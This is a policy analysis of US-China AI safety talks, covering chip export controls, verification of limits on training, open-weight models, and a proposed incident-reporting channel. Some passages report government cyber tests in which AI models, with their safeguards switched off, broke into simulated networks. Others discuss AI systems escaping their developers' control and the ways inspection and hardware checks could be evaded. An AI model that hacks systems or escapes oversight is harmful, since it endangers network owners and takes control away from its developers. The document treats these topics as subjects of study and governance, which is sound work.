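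That November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the two governments negotiated when and how to announce this, but neither made its restraint depend on the other's. This made the promise easy to make. It also allowed AI elsewhere in the nuclear system. For example, a human might order a launch because software wrongly reported incoming missiles, and this would not break the promise. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua CISS, thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic and wants the two countries to agree on "red lines" for its use. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article from May 2026, summarises this and other Chinese views.

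The governments held no more formal talks on AI risks until 2026. After the Beijing summit in May, Bessent said a new dialogue could begin within four to eight weeks and would aim to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", such as terrorists and criminals. China confirmed the dialogue but not the timetable, and the dialogue took four months to begin.

During those months the dispute spread from chips to AI models. Anthropic had already refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos, its model that could find unknown flaws in software. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to restrict foreign access to Mythos and Fable, a version with safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. In response, Anthropic withdrew Fable from public use. By mid-July the government had lifted its controls on Fable 5 but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved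 American users.

Bessent and He Lifeng met in New York in September, and the two countries held their first AI dialogue there. It took place under the mechanism they use for trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Earlier that month, Kimmel had argued that officials already discussed export controls in economic channels and should keep them there. The AI dialogue now takes place in those channels too. China's Commerce Ministry listed tariffs, the two new boards and the trade truce among the subjects of the trade talks, but not chips. Still, the same two officials lead both sets of talks, so either could make progress on AI depend on chips without changing forums.

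*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the almost identical sentences about the dialogue that the two governments published after Trump and Xi met in Washington. Both governments promised another exchange in November and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text still called it AI.

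It was also unclear how much Trump wanted from the talks. Roytburg reported that hours before Trump and Xi appeared together, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". By mid-November the governments had not announced who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

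### The chip rule of November 2026

In October the United States ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products. China's Commerce Ministry objected (China Economic Net, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026). Four weeks later the US Commerce Department announced a rule to close a loophole in its chip controls. Chinese companies could not import the best American chips, but they could rent time on them in other countries' data centres.

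Under the rule, exporters need a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion to China. Data centres anywhere also need a licence to supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or countries under a US arms embargo, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026).

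EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) gives the threshold for some of this access as 12 million TPP, or total processing performance. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. About 760 Nvidia H200 chips would reach the threshold. That may be plenty for a small firm running a product, but a leading developer training a new model would want many times more.

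| November 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 10th | Bessent says the Shenzhen meeting will advance the AI dialogue |
| 16th | The United States announces the chip rule |
| 17th | China condemns the rule and threatens countermeasures |
| 19th | The rule takes effect, and Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |
| 20th | Bessent says the leaders agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI |

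The rule's effective date comes from the law firm Morrison Foerster. Beijing had already responded by then. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it went against what the two sides had agreed, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry said China would take countermeasures if the United States persisted, but named none. Neither ministry's published remarks mentioned the AI dialogue.

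Two days later Xi told Trump that their countries should coordinate more closely to guard against AI's security risks. Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), the Chinese account of the meeting, does not mention chips or the military AI agreement that Bessent announced the next day. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC he and Xi both favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what these would be. Trump also rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

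The dialogue therefore survived the chip rule, at least for the moment, but November was a weak test. China was hosting a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders and would have embarrassed itself by turning Trump away. China also had little to suspend, since the incident channel had mostly not been put into practice. The governments had promised another exchange on AI that month, but neither appears to have announced a separate meeting of experts.

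Much of the rule's effect is also still to come. Overseas data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain licences (Sputnik, 2026, *中国商务部回应美收紧AI芯片出口管制*, "China's Commerce Ministry responds to tighter US export controls on AI chips"). That period ends around mid-February. Before then, Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December, and the trade truce expires on 10 January (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). A deadline for a minerals deal is also approaching (Stan, 2026, *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs*). Beijing may be saving its response for those negotiations.

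Keeping chips out of the safety talks probably did not cause the rule. By July, members of Congress already wanted limits on who could use American technology in other countries' data centres. Since 2024, the Commerce and Justice Departments had been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. A freeze on new controls, like the Antarctic Treaty's freeze on territorial claims, would have prevented the rule, but it would also have required American officials to leave a known loophole open for as long as the talks lasted. They have shown no interest in doing that.

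The American government also has a practical reason to keep the subjects apart. Bessent runs the AI dialogue, but the Commerce Department under Howard Lutnick writes the chip rules. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), citing CNN, reports that the administration is divided over selling chips abroad and that Bessent challenged Lutnick in the White House Situation Room earlier in November. Bessent would have trouble promising He Lifeng anything on chips without first settling that dispute. In Beijing, the same ministry announced the first AI dialogue in September and threatened countermeasures over chips in November.

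### Technical exchange without bargaining

MacCarthy and Schonander think American and Chinese specialists should use the safety talks to compare how they test models and reduce the dangers they find, not to negotiate. The specialists would meet regularly and start with three topics: cyberattacks, help with making weapons of mass destruction, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. The talks would leave out chip controls and Chinese access to American models. The specialists could study how to make open-weight models safer, but the United States would not press China to stop releasing them.

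The advantage is that nobody has to give anything up. Suppose American specialists show a Chinese developer a better way to check whether a model will help someone make a dangerous virus. The developer has its own reasons to use the test, and Americans are safer if it does. Neither government has to trust a promise. MacCarthy and Schonander call this approach "parallel", a term they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, meaning that each side acts because it thinks the measure is sensible, whatever the other does.

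This works only for measures that each side would want to take alone. A company could lose its lead by holding back a powerful model for six months of testing, so it might agree to wait only if its rivals waited too. Comparing test methods does not solve that problem. Kimmel also writes that some American sceptics worry both governments might hold talks to look responsible, or to delay binding rules, and then do nothing.

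Even technical exchange carries some risk. A detailed test of whether a model can break into a power grid also partly explains how to do it. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former US officials say the talks could give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials have presumably thought of this too, and may share less as a result.

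MacCarthy and Schonander accept that red lines and limits on releasing models might come later, once the specialists have built a minimum of trust. They may be right that nothing more ambitious is possible yet. But by Kydd's argument, an exchange that requires no sacrifice would build little trust, so those measures might never follow.

### Tighter controls and separate talks

Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in the Biden administration, also wants to keep chips out of the safety talks. He thinks Beijing sees American interest in talks as a chance to win concessions that would help it catch up. He would tighten the controls to increase the American lead as much as possible. Domino Theory reports his view that the United States could then develop whatever AI regulations it thought best and press China to adopt them. McGuire hopes for agreements that place some constraints on Chinese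 AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander, who quote him, think he expects too much.

Anthropic made a related argument for tighter controls in a policy memo in May. It argued that if Chinese models catch up, companies in both countries will release products sooner, with less testing, and both governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. For example, if a thorough safety test took four months, an American developer with a one-year lead over its Chinese rivals could run the test and still be eight months ahead, but one with a three-month lead would end up a month behind.

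The argument is weaker if the developer's closest rival is another American company, because limits on China don't reduce the pressure from that rival. The limits also give no extra time to the Chinese developer, which is already a year behind and has the most reason to skip the test. Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers, so it would have a commercial interest in the controls even if they did nothing for safety.

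Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, objects that Anthropic does not explain how safety cooperation would survive the hostility its policy would cause. He thinks publicly attributing Chinese progress to loopholes and theft will make technical talks harder. McGuire answers that even tightening the controls further would not rule out cooperation on safety.

The Shenzhen meeting gives McGuire's argument some support, because Xi asked for closer coordination on the day the chip rule took effect. But McGuire wants China to accept limits on its own AI, and Xi didn't offer any. If Beijing believes the United States is using chip controls to hold it back, it has reason to distrust any further limits Washington proposes.

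### Looser controls in return for a safety pact

Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, would include chips in the talks. He calls US export controls on them "an act of aggression" and argues that they have not stopped China from building powerful AI. He therefore thinks the United States should consider loosening the controls in exchange for an agreement on safety.

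Mallaby's two points are somewhat in tension. If the controls hardly slow China down, Beijing should not be willing to concede much to get rid of them. But Xi made looser controls one of his main requests in September, so he presumably values them. In that case, the United States would also be giving up something valuable, and the trade would make sense only if it valued the safety pact more.

A harder problem is that the United States could not get the chips back. China could accept them, keep its safety promises for a year and then break them, perhaps in a laboratory that no foreigner could inspect. MacCarthy and Schonander say Washington should not even consider such a trade.

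Washington could reduce this risk by licensing chips in stages. If it licensed 100,000 chips in four equal batches and China broke the agreement after the first, China would have gained only 25,000. Renting out computing power would be safer still, because a data centre can cut off a customer. The November rule requires licences for this kind of access, and officials will judge applications case by case, so they could in principle grant licences while China kept a safety agreement and refuse them if it did not. Nothing suggests that they designed the rule for this purpose, though, and they would still need a way to detect Chinese cheating.

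### Chinese objections

Chinese state media have accused the United States of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. In May, Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, made the complaint more carefully, arguing that the harder each country seeks security through technological superiority, the less secure both may become. She supports cooperation on testing, incident reports and a limited list of serious dangers, but says China would not accept "being folded passively" into rules that the United States had written alone. She also warned against using AI security to justify restrictions, including on cloud services. Six months later, the Commerce Department restricted rented computing power, a type of cloud service.

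Some Chinese experts support talks even while the chip controls remain. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua CISS, called a sweeping agreement "unrealistic" and recommended narrow subjects on which the two countries' interests overlap. She suggested comparing safety tests, agreeing on terminology and practising for AI emergencies, partly because one country might mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. Her list is similar to MacCarthy and Schonander's. These Chinese experts do not speak for their government, but Xi's remarks in Shenzhen were consistent with their advice.

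An American official could reply that cooperation on safety has never required free trade in the technology concerned. The United States and its allies restricted computer exports to the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War, and the superpowers still signed arms control treaties. China itself restricts exports of rare earths.

But the Soviet comparison also supports the Chinese side. The Soviet Union had roughly caught up in missiles by the time it signed SALT I, so the treaty did not keep it behind. China would be accepting limits on AI while it was behind and the chip controls kept it there. Kimmel thinks China's nuclear policy is a better guide to its behaviour on AI. China appears to be racing for parity with the United States before it will negotiate.

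### A treaty that limits training

Supporters of a comprehensive treaty want governments to limit the training of new models. Comparing tests would not be enough if the main danger came from building increasingly powerful systems. Kimmel, who is sceptical, describes one such proposal, Plan A, in which the United States and China would declare their computing power and agree to pause AI training by 2029.

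Negotiators could not keep chips out of a treaty like this. To check that a country had paused training, inspectors would need to know roughly how many advanced chips it had and what they were doing. They would also have to watch rented chips, because a Chinese company could obey a pause at home and train its next model on chips rented in Malaysia. The information officials collect to enforce export controls might help, but Beijing would be wary of giving inspectors a list of its chips while the United States was trying to limit its supply.

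Kimmel expects China to see such proposals as a covert way to contain its rise. Whether China would be right depends on the terms. Suppose the largest American training run so far used 10 units of computing power and the largest Chinese one used 3. If both countries stopped training new models, the gap would remain, which gives China a reason to refuse. If they instead agreed that no run could exceed 10 units, China could catch up while the United States stayed at 10, so the United States would have a reason to refuse. It would accept the cap only if it feared what a 20-unit run might produce more than it valued staying ahead.

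Neither government currently wants anything like a treaty under which inspectors would count chips and detect training. Trump's rejection of global regulation would rule it out even if China were willing. Supporters can fairly answer that governments changed their minds about CFCs and chemical weapons within a few years, and that a serious accident might change their minds about AI. That possibility is a good reason to work out inspection methods in advance, but it is no basis for predicting when a treaty might become possible.

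### Kimmel's poll

Kimmel polled 13 people before the September summit to find out which subjects had the best chance. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six worked on AI safety or in unofficial dialogues between experts from the two countries. Each person rated 12 possible subjects for the AI talks from 1 to 5 on feasibility and value. Feasibility meant the chance that government talks could make meaningful progress, and value meant the subject's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

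Both groups thought cooperation was valuable, but they disagreed about whether it would work. The former officials rated only two subjects above 50 percent for feasibility, presumably meaning above the middle of the scale. One was nuclear risk, on which the governments had already reached an agreement. The other was using new AI models to find and fix flaws in open-source software. The safety group was more optimistic about nearly every subject and considered them more urgent.

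When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four subjects did best:

- the risk that current or near-future models could help people make chemical, biological, nuclear or similar weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- dangers from non-state actors
- nuclear risk

Kimmel recommends starting with a working group on the weapons risks. The group would first share information, since this requires little from either side, and move on to closer technical and political cooperation if that went well. Neither government gains much when the other fails to control these risks. A terrorist with a new virus would threaten both countries, whichever one had built the model.

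The sample is too small to rank the subjects confidently. If one of the seven former officials had changed a rating from 1 to 5, the group's average would have risen by almost 0.6 points on the 1-to-5 scale, and in the group of six it would have risen by almost 0.7. Kimmel found the participants through professional contacts, and some of the safety group through referrals, so people who shared Kimmel's outlook may have been more likely to take part. A panel recruited by a different former diplomat might have been more pessimistic.

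The difference between the groups is more believable than the ranking because it appeared across nearly all the subjects, but it does not show which group is right. The former officials have watched real negotiations fail, though mostly on other issues and before AI models became so capable. People in unofficial dialogues know the technical problems better but have less practice at getting a government's agreement.

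Kimmel took some of the subjects from an earlier study, *Promising Topics for US-China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, so the list was probably weighted towards subjects that someone already considered suitable. The participants also rated each subject separately. Their answers suggest where talks might begin, but the participants were not choosing between talks with chips and talks without them.

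## Which AI disputes can wait

Governments did well by leaving some disputes out of arms, climate and trade agreements, and badly by leaving out others. Five questions cover most of the difference:

- Does the thing in dispute change while the talks wait, and who gains? Antarctica hardly changed, but the superpowers added thousands of warheads to their missiles.
- Is the omitted issue the price one side wants for the agreed one? Developing countries wanted a share of seabed minerals in return for giving navies free passage.
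- Can the parties verify the agreed part without the omitted part? They could in 1963, because monitors could detect nuclear tests in the air without visiting underground sites.
- What happens if nobody returns to the dispute? Scientists can go on working in Antarctica without knowing who owns it, but Iranian soldiers suffered from the lack of a ban on making nerve gas.
- Does the default rule favour whoever wants no decision? Oil exporters have had a veto in the climate talks ever since governments failed to agree on a voting rule.

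Which AI disputes can wait depends partly on what governments are trying to agree on. Negotiators can leave chips out of an agreement on sharing warnings about accidents, but they can hardly leave them out of one that limits the training of new models.

| Dispute | Who gains from delay | Is it the price of a safety deal? | Can a safety deal be verified without it? | If nobody returns to it | Who is content with no decision | Can it wait? |
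|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | The US now, perhaps China later | Probably, for limits on training | Yes for incident reports, no for limits on training | Two separate chip industries | The US, which sets the controls alone | Yes, during technical talks |
| Military uses | Armed forces that adopt AI fastest | No sign of it | Yes for rules on products, no for limits on training | AI spreads through armed forces | Countries with advanced weapons | Limits may have to, accident prevention need not |
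| Open-weight models | Developers who publish, and criminals | No sign of it | Partly | Dangerous models spread for good | Chinese developers | Not for the most dangerous models |
| Limits on training or automated research | Leading developers | No sign of it | Yes for incident reports | Stronger models and harder inspections | Both governments | No, but neither will negotiate yet |
| Values such as censorship | Nobody in particular | No | Mostly | Each country keeps its own rules | Both governments | Yes, at a cost to people who are censored |

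### How quickly the dangers are growing

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can break into simulated company networks. AISI reported that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI estimates the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete it, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

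AISI then built a harder network called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both newer OpenAI models broke into it in every run they completed. The institute had spent five months on the network, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said it had expected the test "to hold for a lot longer". *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's median time as 15.4 hours and its median cost as $168. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt.

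AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start, so these results don't mean that a criminal could do the same with the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra. But models went from a first success against a weak network to repeated success against a strong one in only about seven months, and the US–China dialogue took four of those months to begin.

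The tests cover only hacking, so they don't measure how fast AI is getting better at, say, helping people make biological weapons. But according to The Decoder, AISI thinks hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and working without supervision. If so, governments can't easily slow the growth of this one skill, and an agreement they review every few years may be out of date by its first review.

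### Chip controls

The United States gains from delay for now, because export controls are holding back China's supply of computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that the Huawei site, one of China's largest AI data centres, has the capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. This is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and they expect the Huawei site to remain far behind until at least 2028. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, and they think export controls make it unlikely to catch up by 2030.

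China looks closer on other measures. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, describe how its rapid construction of power plants could narrow the gap, since data centres need a great deal of electricity. Chinese models are also much less far behind than Chinese chips. In July, two leading Chinese open-weight models were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months before them, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

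Each government can therefore find some reason to expect better terms later, which makes an early settlement unlikely. But a short delay should not weaken either side's bargaining position much. Looser controls are valuable to Beijing only while Chinese companies can't make enough good chips themselves. If Somala and Bye are right, that shortage will last several years, so Washington would still have something to offer in 2028.

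The dispute over chip export controls can probably wait while the talks are about testing methods or accidents, because China has joined those talks without getting any relief from the controls. If nobody returns to the dispute, the likely result is two separate chip industries and more restrictions. That would be expensive and worsen relations, but it wouldn't stop officials from warning each other about a dangerous model.

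### Limits on training and automated research

Delay probably does the most harm to limits on training. Many proposals would set a compute threshold, an amount of computing power above which developers need permission to train a model or may not train it at all. Governments can count chips more easily than they can predict how dangerous a model will be. But as developers learn to get the same abilities from less computing power, a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of dangerous models, and a lower one will be harder to enforce.

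Suppose a dangerous model takes 80,000 advanced chips to train today, and the number halves every year. In three years, 10,000 chips would be enough. A data centre with that many H100s uses about 10 megawatts, roughly the smallest that satellites can reliably find, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Inspectors could rely on satellites for three years under a treaty that took effect now. If the treaty took effect in 2029, they would soon need another method.

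Koopmanschap and Barten examined eight proposals for verifying and enforcing AI agreements. Inspectors would have to monitor known data centres, track new chips and find hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect monitoring and tracking to stay feasible even if dangerous models come to need far fewer chips, partly because only a handful of companies can make advanced chips. Finding hidden chips would become impractical first, because a small data centre looks much like any other building. They considered only whether the methods could work technically, not whether governments would allow them.

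The search would already be difficult. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings for only 15 percent. Epoch AI used public sources and looked only for large sites, so intelligence agencies could presumably do better. Of the 4.5 million chips it has not traced to an owner, it attributes about 1.1 million to China. Some of the rest belong to smaller companies it knows about, but hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

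Inspectors may later have to find every chip sold before tracking begins. Governments could make a future limit easier to enforce by starting a register of new chips now. They would have to discuss chips to do this, but could do it before agreeing on what the limit should be.

Limits on automated AI research would be harder still to verify. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would let officials slow the connections between chips so that companies could run existing models but not train large new ones. This might do little to stop AI agents from inventing better training methods. An agent writing code for a new model uses chips in much the same way as one writing code for a bank, so inspectors would need to know what the agents were working on.

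Judged by the five questions, limits on training are the worst dispute to postpone, but insisting on them now would probably end the talks. That leaves negotiators to decide what to prepare in the meantime, and verification is the obvious candidate.

### Whether verification depends on chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews to describe six ways of checking large-scale AI work. Three use hardware: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence.

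Baker and colleagues think each method could eventually provide meaningful evidence on its own, so a government would have to defeat several at once to cheat without being caught. But a determined government could probably get around the hardware methods until engineers have made substantial progress. Whistleblowers and interviews need much less preparation, though it is unclear how well they would work if staff were loyal or afraid. Another survey, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), similarly finds that the tools treaties need most are still in research and development. These include meters built into chips, methods of proving how a company trained a model, and off-switches.

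Inspectors would have to keep track of chips to verify a limit on training, and the draft treaty would even require switching off any they could not check. But the two countries wouldn't need to settle who may buy which chips, and they might not even need to trust each other's hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring a whole cluster of chips at the link between its data centre and the outside world. This might suit two countries that increasingly use different chips and suspect each other of tampering with them.

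Research on verification could also make it easier to return to the chip export dispute later, even though the talks leave it out. Baker and colleagues suggest that American officials might not need to ban chip sales to whole countries if they could check how foreign buyers used the chips.

### Open-weight models

Leaving open-weight models out of the talks conflicts with one of the talks' aims. The American government wants to keep powerful models away from terrorists and criminals, but once a developer publishes an open-weight model, users can remove its safeguards and nobody can take back the copies.

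The time to prepare for each new danger also seems to be getting shorter. In AISI's tests, open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind the best closed models at hacking. The open-weight models it tested in 2026 were four to seven months behind. If that gap holds, an open-weight model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in mid-November, will appear between March and June 2027. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will match the latest jumps in ability.

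A general ban on open-weight releases would be a bad trade even if China accepted it. Companies can run open-weight models without sending private data to anyone, and safety researchers can study them in ways that closed models don't allow. Most of the argument about openness can wait, but testing the most capable models for a few severe dangers before release cannot wait very long. Foreign experts could test a published model, so they would often notice if its developer had broken a promise to hold back dangerous ones. By then little could be done about that model, though they could be more suspicious of the developer's next promise.

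### Military uses

If limits on military AI are delayed, armed forces will gain experience with the technology and some will become reluctant to give it up, as they did with multiple-warhead missiles. But neither the United States nor China seems willing to accept such limits in return for an agreement on civilian AI, so insisting on them would probably block the agreement.

Military and civilian uses are hard to separate when the danger is hacking. A model that can break into a company's network is useful to both the company's security staff and a foreign intelligence agency. The United States and China could agree to keep such models from criminals while still using them against each other, much as their 2015 cyber agreement left out spying. Such an agreement would be worth having, but it would not reduce the risk that one government's attack gets out of control.

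Governments can work on preventing accidents without waiting for limits on weapons. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). This made both countries safer, and neither had to give up a weapon. Governments might also be able to share methods of keeping AI agents from exceeding their orders, as long as explaining those methods didn't reveal how to make the agents more effective.

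### Values, and what each government already worries about

Disagreements about censorship change slowly, and neither government needs to settle them before testing a model for biological dangers. If the governments never return to the subject, people in China will keep using censored chatbots. That is a real harm, but including censorship in the safety talks seems unlikely to reduce it.

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for subjects on which the two countries already think alike. They collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in April 2024, including government policies and company reports, and read them in the original languages. They sorted 430 passages by the risk or policy each discussed, then rated the overlap on each subject as strong, moderate or weak.

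| Overlap | Risks | Ways of dealing with them |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users knowing too little about a system, unreliability | Using AI to improve safety, consulting people outside government |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity, bias, lack of robustness, models that nobody can explain | Testing models, outside audits, licensing, watermarks |
| Weak | Privacy | Disclosing information, risk assessments, liability |

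American and Chinese documents overlap most on fairly ordinary problems and less on dangerous capabilities. The American documents discussed models escaping human control much more often. A Chinese standards committee mentioned chemical and biological weapons in one draft of a safety standard but removed the reference from a later one.

A government-linked Chinese institute included hazardous chemicals in its tests, but it originally put them under "content security", along with gambling and pornography. This may allow the kind of agreement that Sunstein described. An American official who worries about terrorism and a Chinese official who worries about illegal content could use the same chemical test without agreeing on why it matters. They would have to keep the test specific, because a general shared standard for "harmful content" might cover political speech.

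The study is already somewhat out of date. Of its 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, and many of those were from a Biden order on AI that Trump has since rescinded. The ratings also relied on judgement, since two of the researchers classified each case and settled disagreements by discussion. And a government may worry about a danger without wanting to discuss it with a rival.

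### What rivals can share without helping each other compete

Bucknall and colleagues instead started with four risks of working with a rival on AI safety. The research might make AI more dangerous everywhere, help the rival catch up, reveal secrets, or give the rival an opportunity for sabotage. They judged how serious these risks were in four areas of research.

Bucknall and colleagues thought research on verification and shared protocols, such as common definitions and safety procedures, was the most suitable for cooperation. A method of proving how much computing power a company used, for example, shouldn't make anyone's models better. A partner might still hide a flaw in a verification tool so it could cheat later, so they suggested developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find such flaws. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly worked together on ways to verify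 limits on nuclear tests.

They were more cautious about shared infrastructure, because a partner could use a jointly owned cluster of chips to build something harmful. They also saw more risk in joint evaluations, the tests of what a model can do. Testers often look for ways to get the best performance out of a model, and a rival could use the same methods to improve its own. Tests of hacking or weapons skills may also reveal what a government knows about its own weaknesses.

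This is awkward for the current dialogue, because Bessent listed methods for testing advanced models as one of its subjects. Bucknall and colleagues don't rule such work out, and tests on less sensitive subjects carry less risk. But by their reasoning, the two countries should begin with verification or a common definition of an AI incident rather than with their most advanced hacking tests. These are informed judgements, not measurements, and the two studies are not fully independent because Siddiqui worked on both.

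### An incident-reporting agreement

Washington and Beijing could agree on narrow rules for using the incident channel they announced in September while setting most of their disputes aside. Each could promise to warn the other within 72 hours if a civilian AI system broke into computers in the other's territory, or escaped its developer's control and might spread abroad. The warning would describe what had happened, whether it was continuing and whom to contact, but not how the system had done it. Officials would also exchange a weekly test message so they would notice a broken or abandoned channel before an emergency.

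This agreement could work without any mention of chips. Both governments have reason to want the warnings, so neither should need to offer a concession elsewhere to get them. Verification would be incomplete, since a government could hide an accident that stayed inside its borders. But the victim of a break-in sometimes discovers it independently and could then check whether a warning had arrived. Reporting an embarrassing failure also involves a small sacrifice, so by Kydd's argument each government would learn more about the other's intentions from a record of honest reports than from a joint statement.

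Negotiators should expect some trouble over definitions, because Siddiqui and colleagues found little overlap on disclosing information. Bucknall and colleagues recommend specifying which incidents are serious enough to report, what a report should contain and who should receive it.

The agreement would include a review after 18 months, when officials would have to discuss whether to include military systems, whether the definitions had missed anything important, and whether a government that received a warning could ask questions about it. If they couldn't agree, the warnings would continue as before. This would protect the channel, but it would also let a government keep military systems out by waiting.

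An expiry clause would put more pressure on that government. Suppose the basic agreement is worth two points a year to each side and a fuller one is worth three. With only a review clause, the governments have a 10 percent chance of reaching the fuller agreement and otherwise keep the basic one, for an average of 2.1 points a year. With an expiry clause, they have a 40 percent chance of reaching the fuller agreement, a 35 percent chance of renewing the basic one and a 25 percent chance of letting it lapse, for an average of 1.9 points. The expiry clause therefore does harm even though it makes the fuller agreement four times as likely. It would be worthwhile only if the chance of a lapse were below 15 percent.

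The real chance of a lapse could easily be higher than that. When China broke off talks with the United States in 2022 because of Taiwan, it had to announce the decision. Under an expiry clause, either government could end the warnings simply by not signing a renewal, or demand a concession on chips or arms sales in return for its signature. As with the WTO's fisheries agreement, the pressure would fall mainly on whichever side valued the agreement more.

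A safer option would be to let only the definitions expire, perhaps every six months, since new models will make those obsolete soonest. If officials failed to update them, each government would have to report every unauthorised break-in by an AI system, however minor, until they did. Both would find this tiresome, so both would have a reason to update the definitions promptly. The main risk is that they would ignore the rule instead, and a government that gets used to ignoring minor reports may become careless about serious ones.
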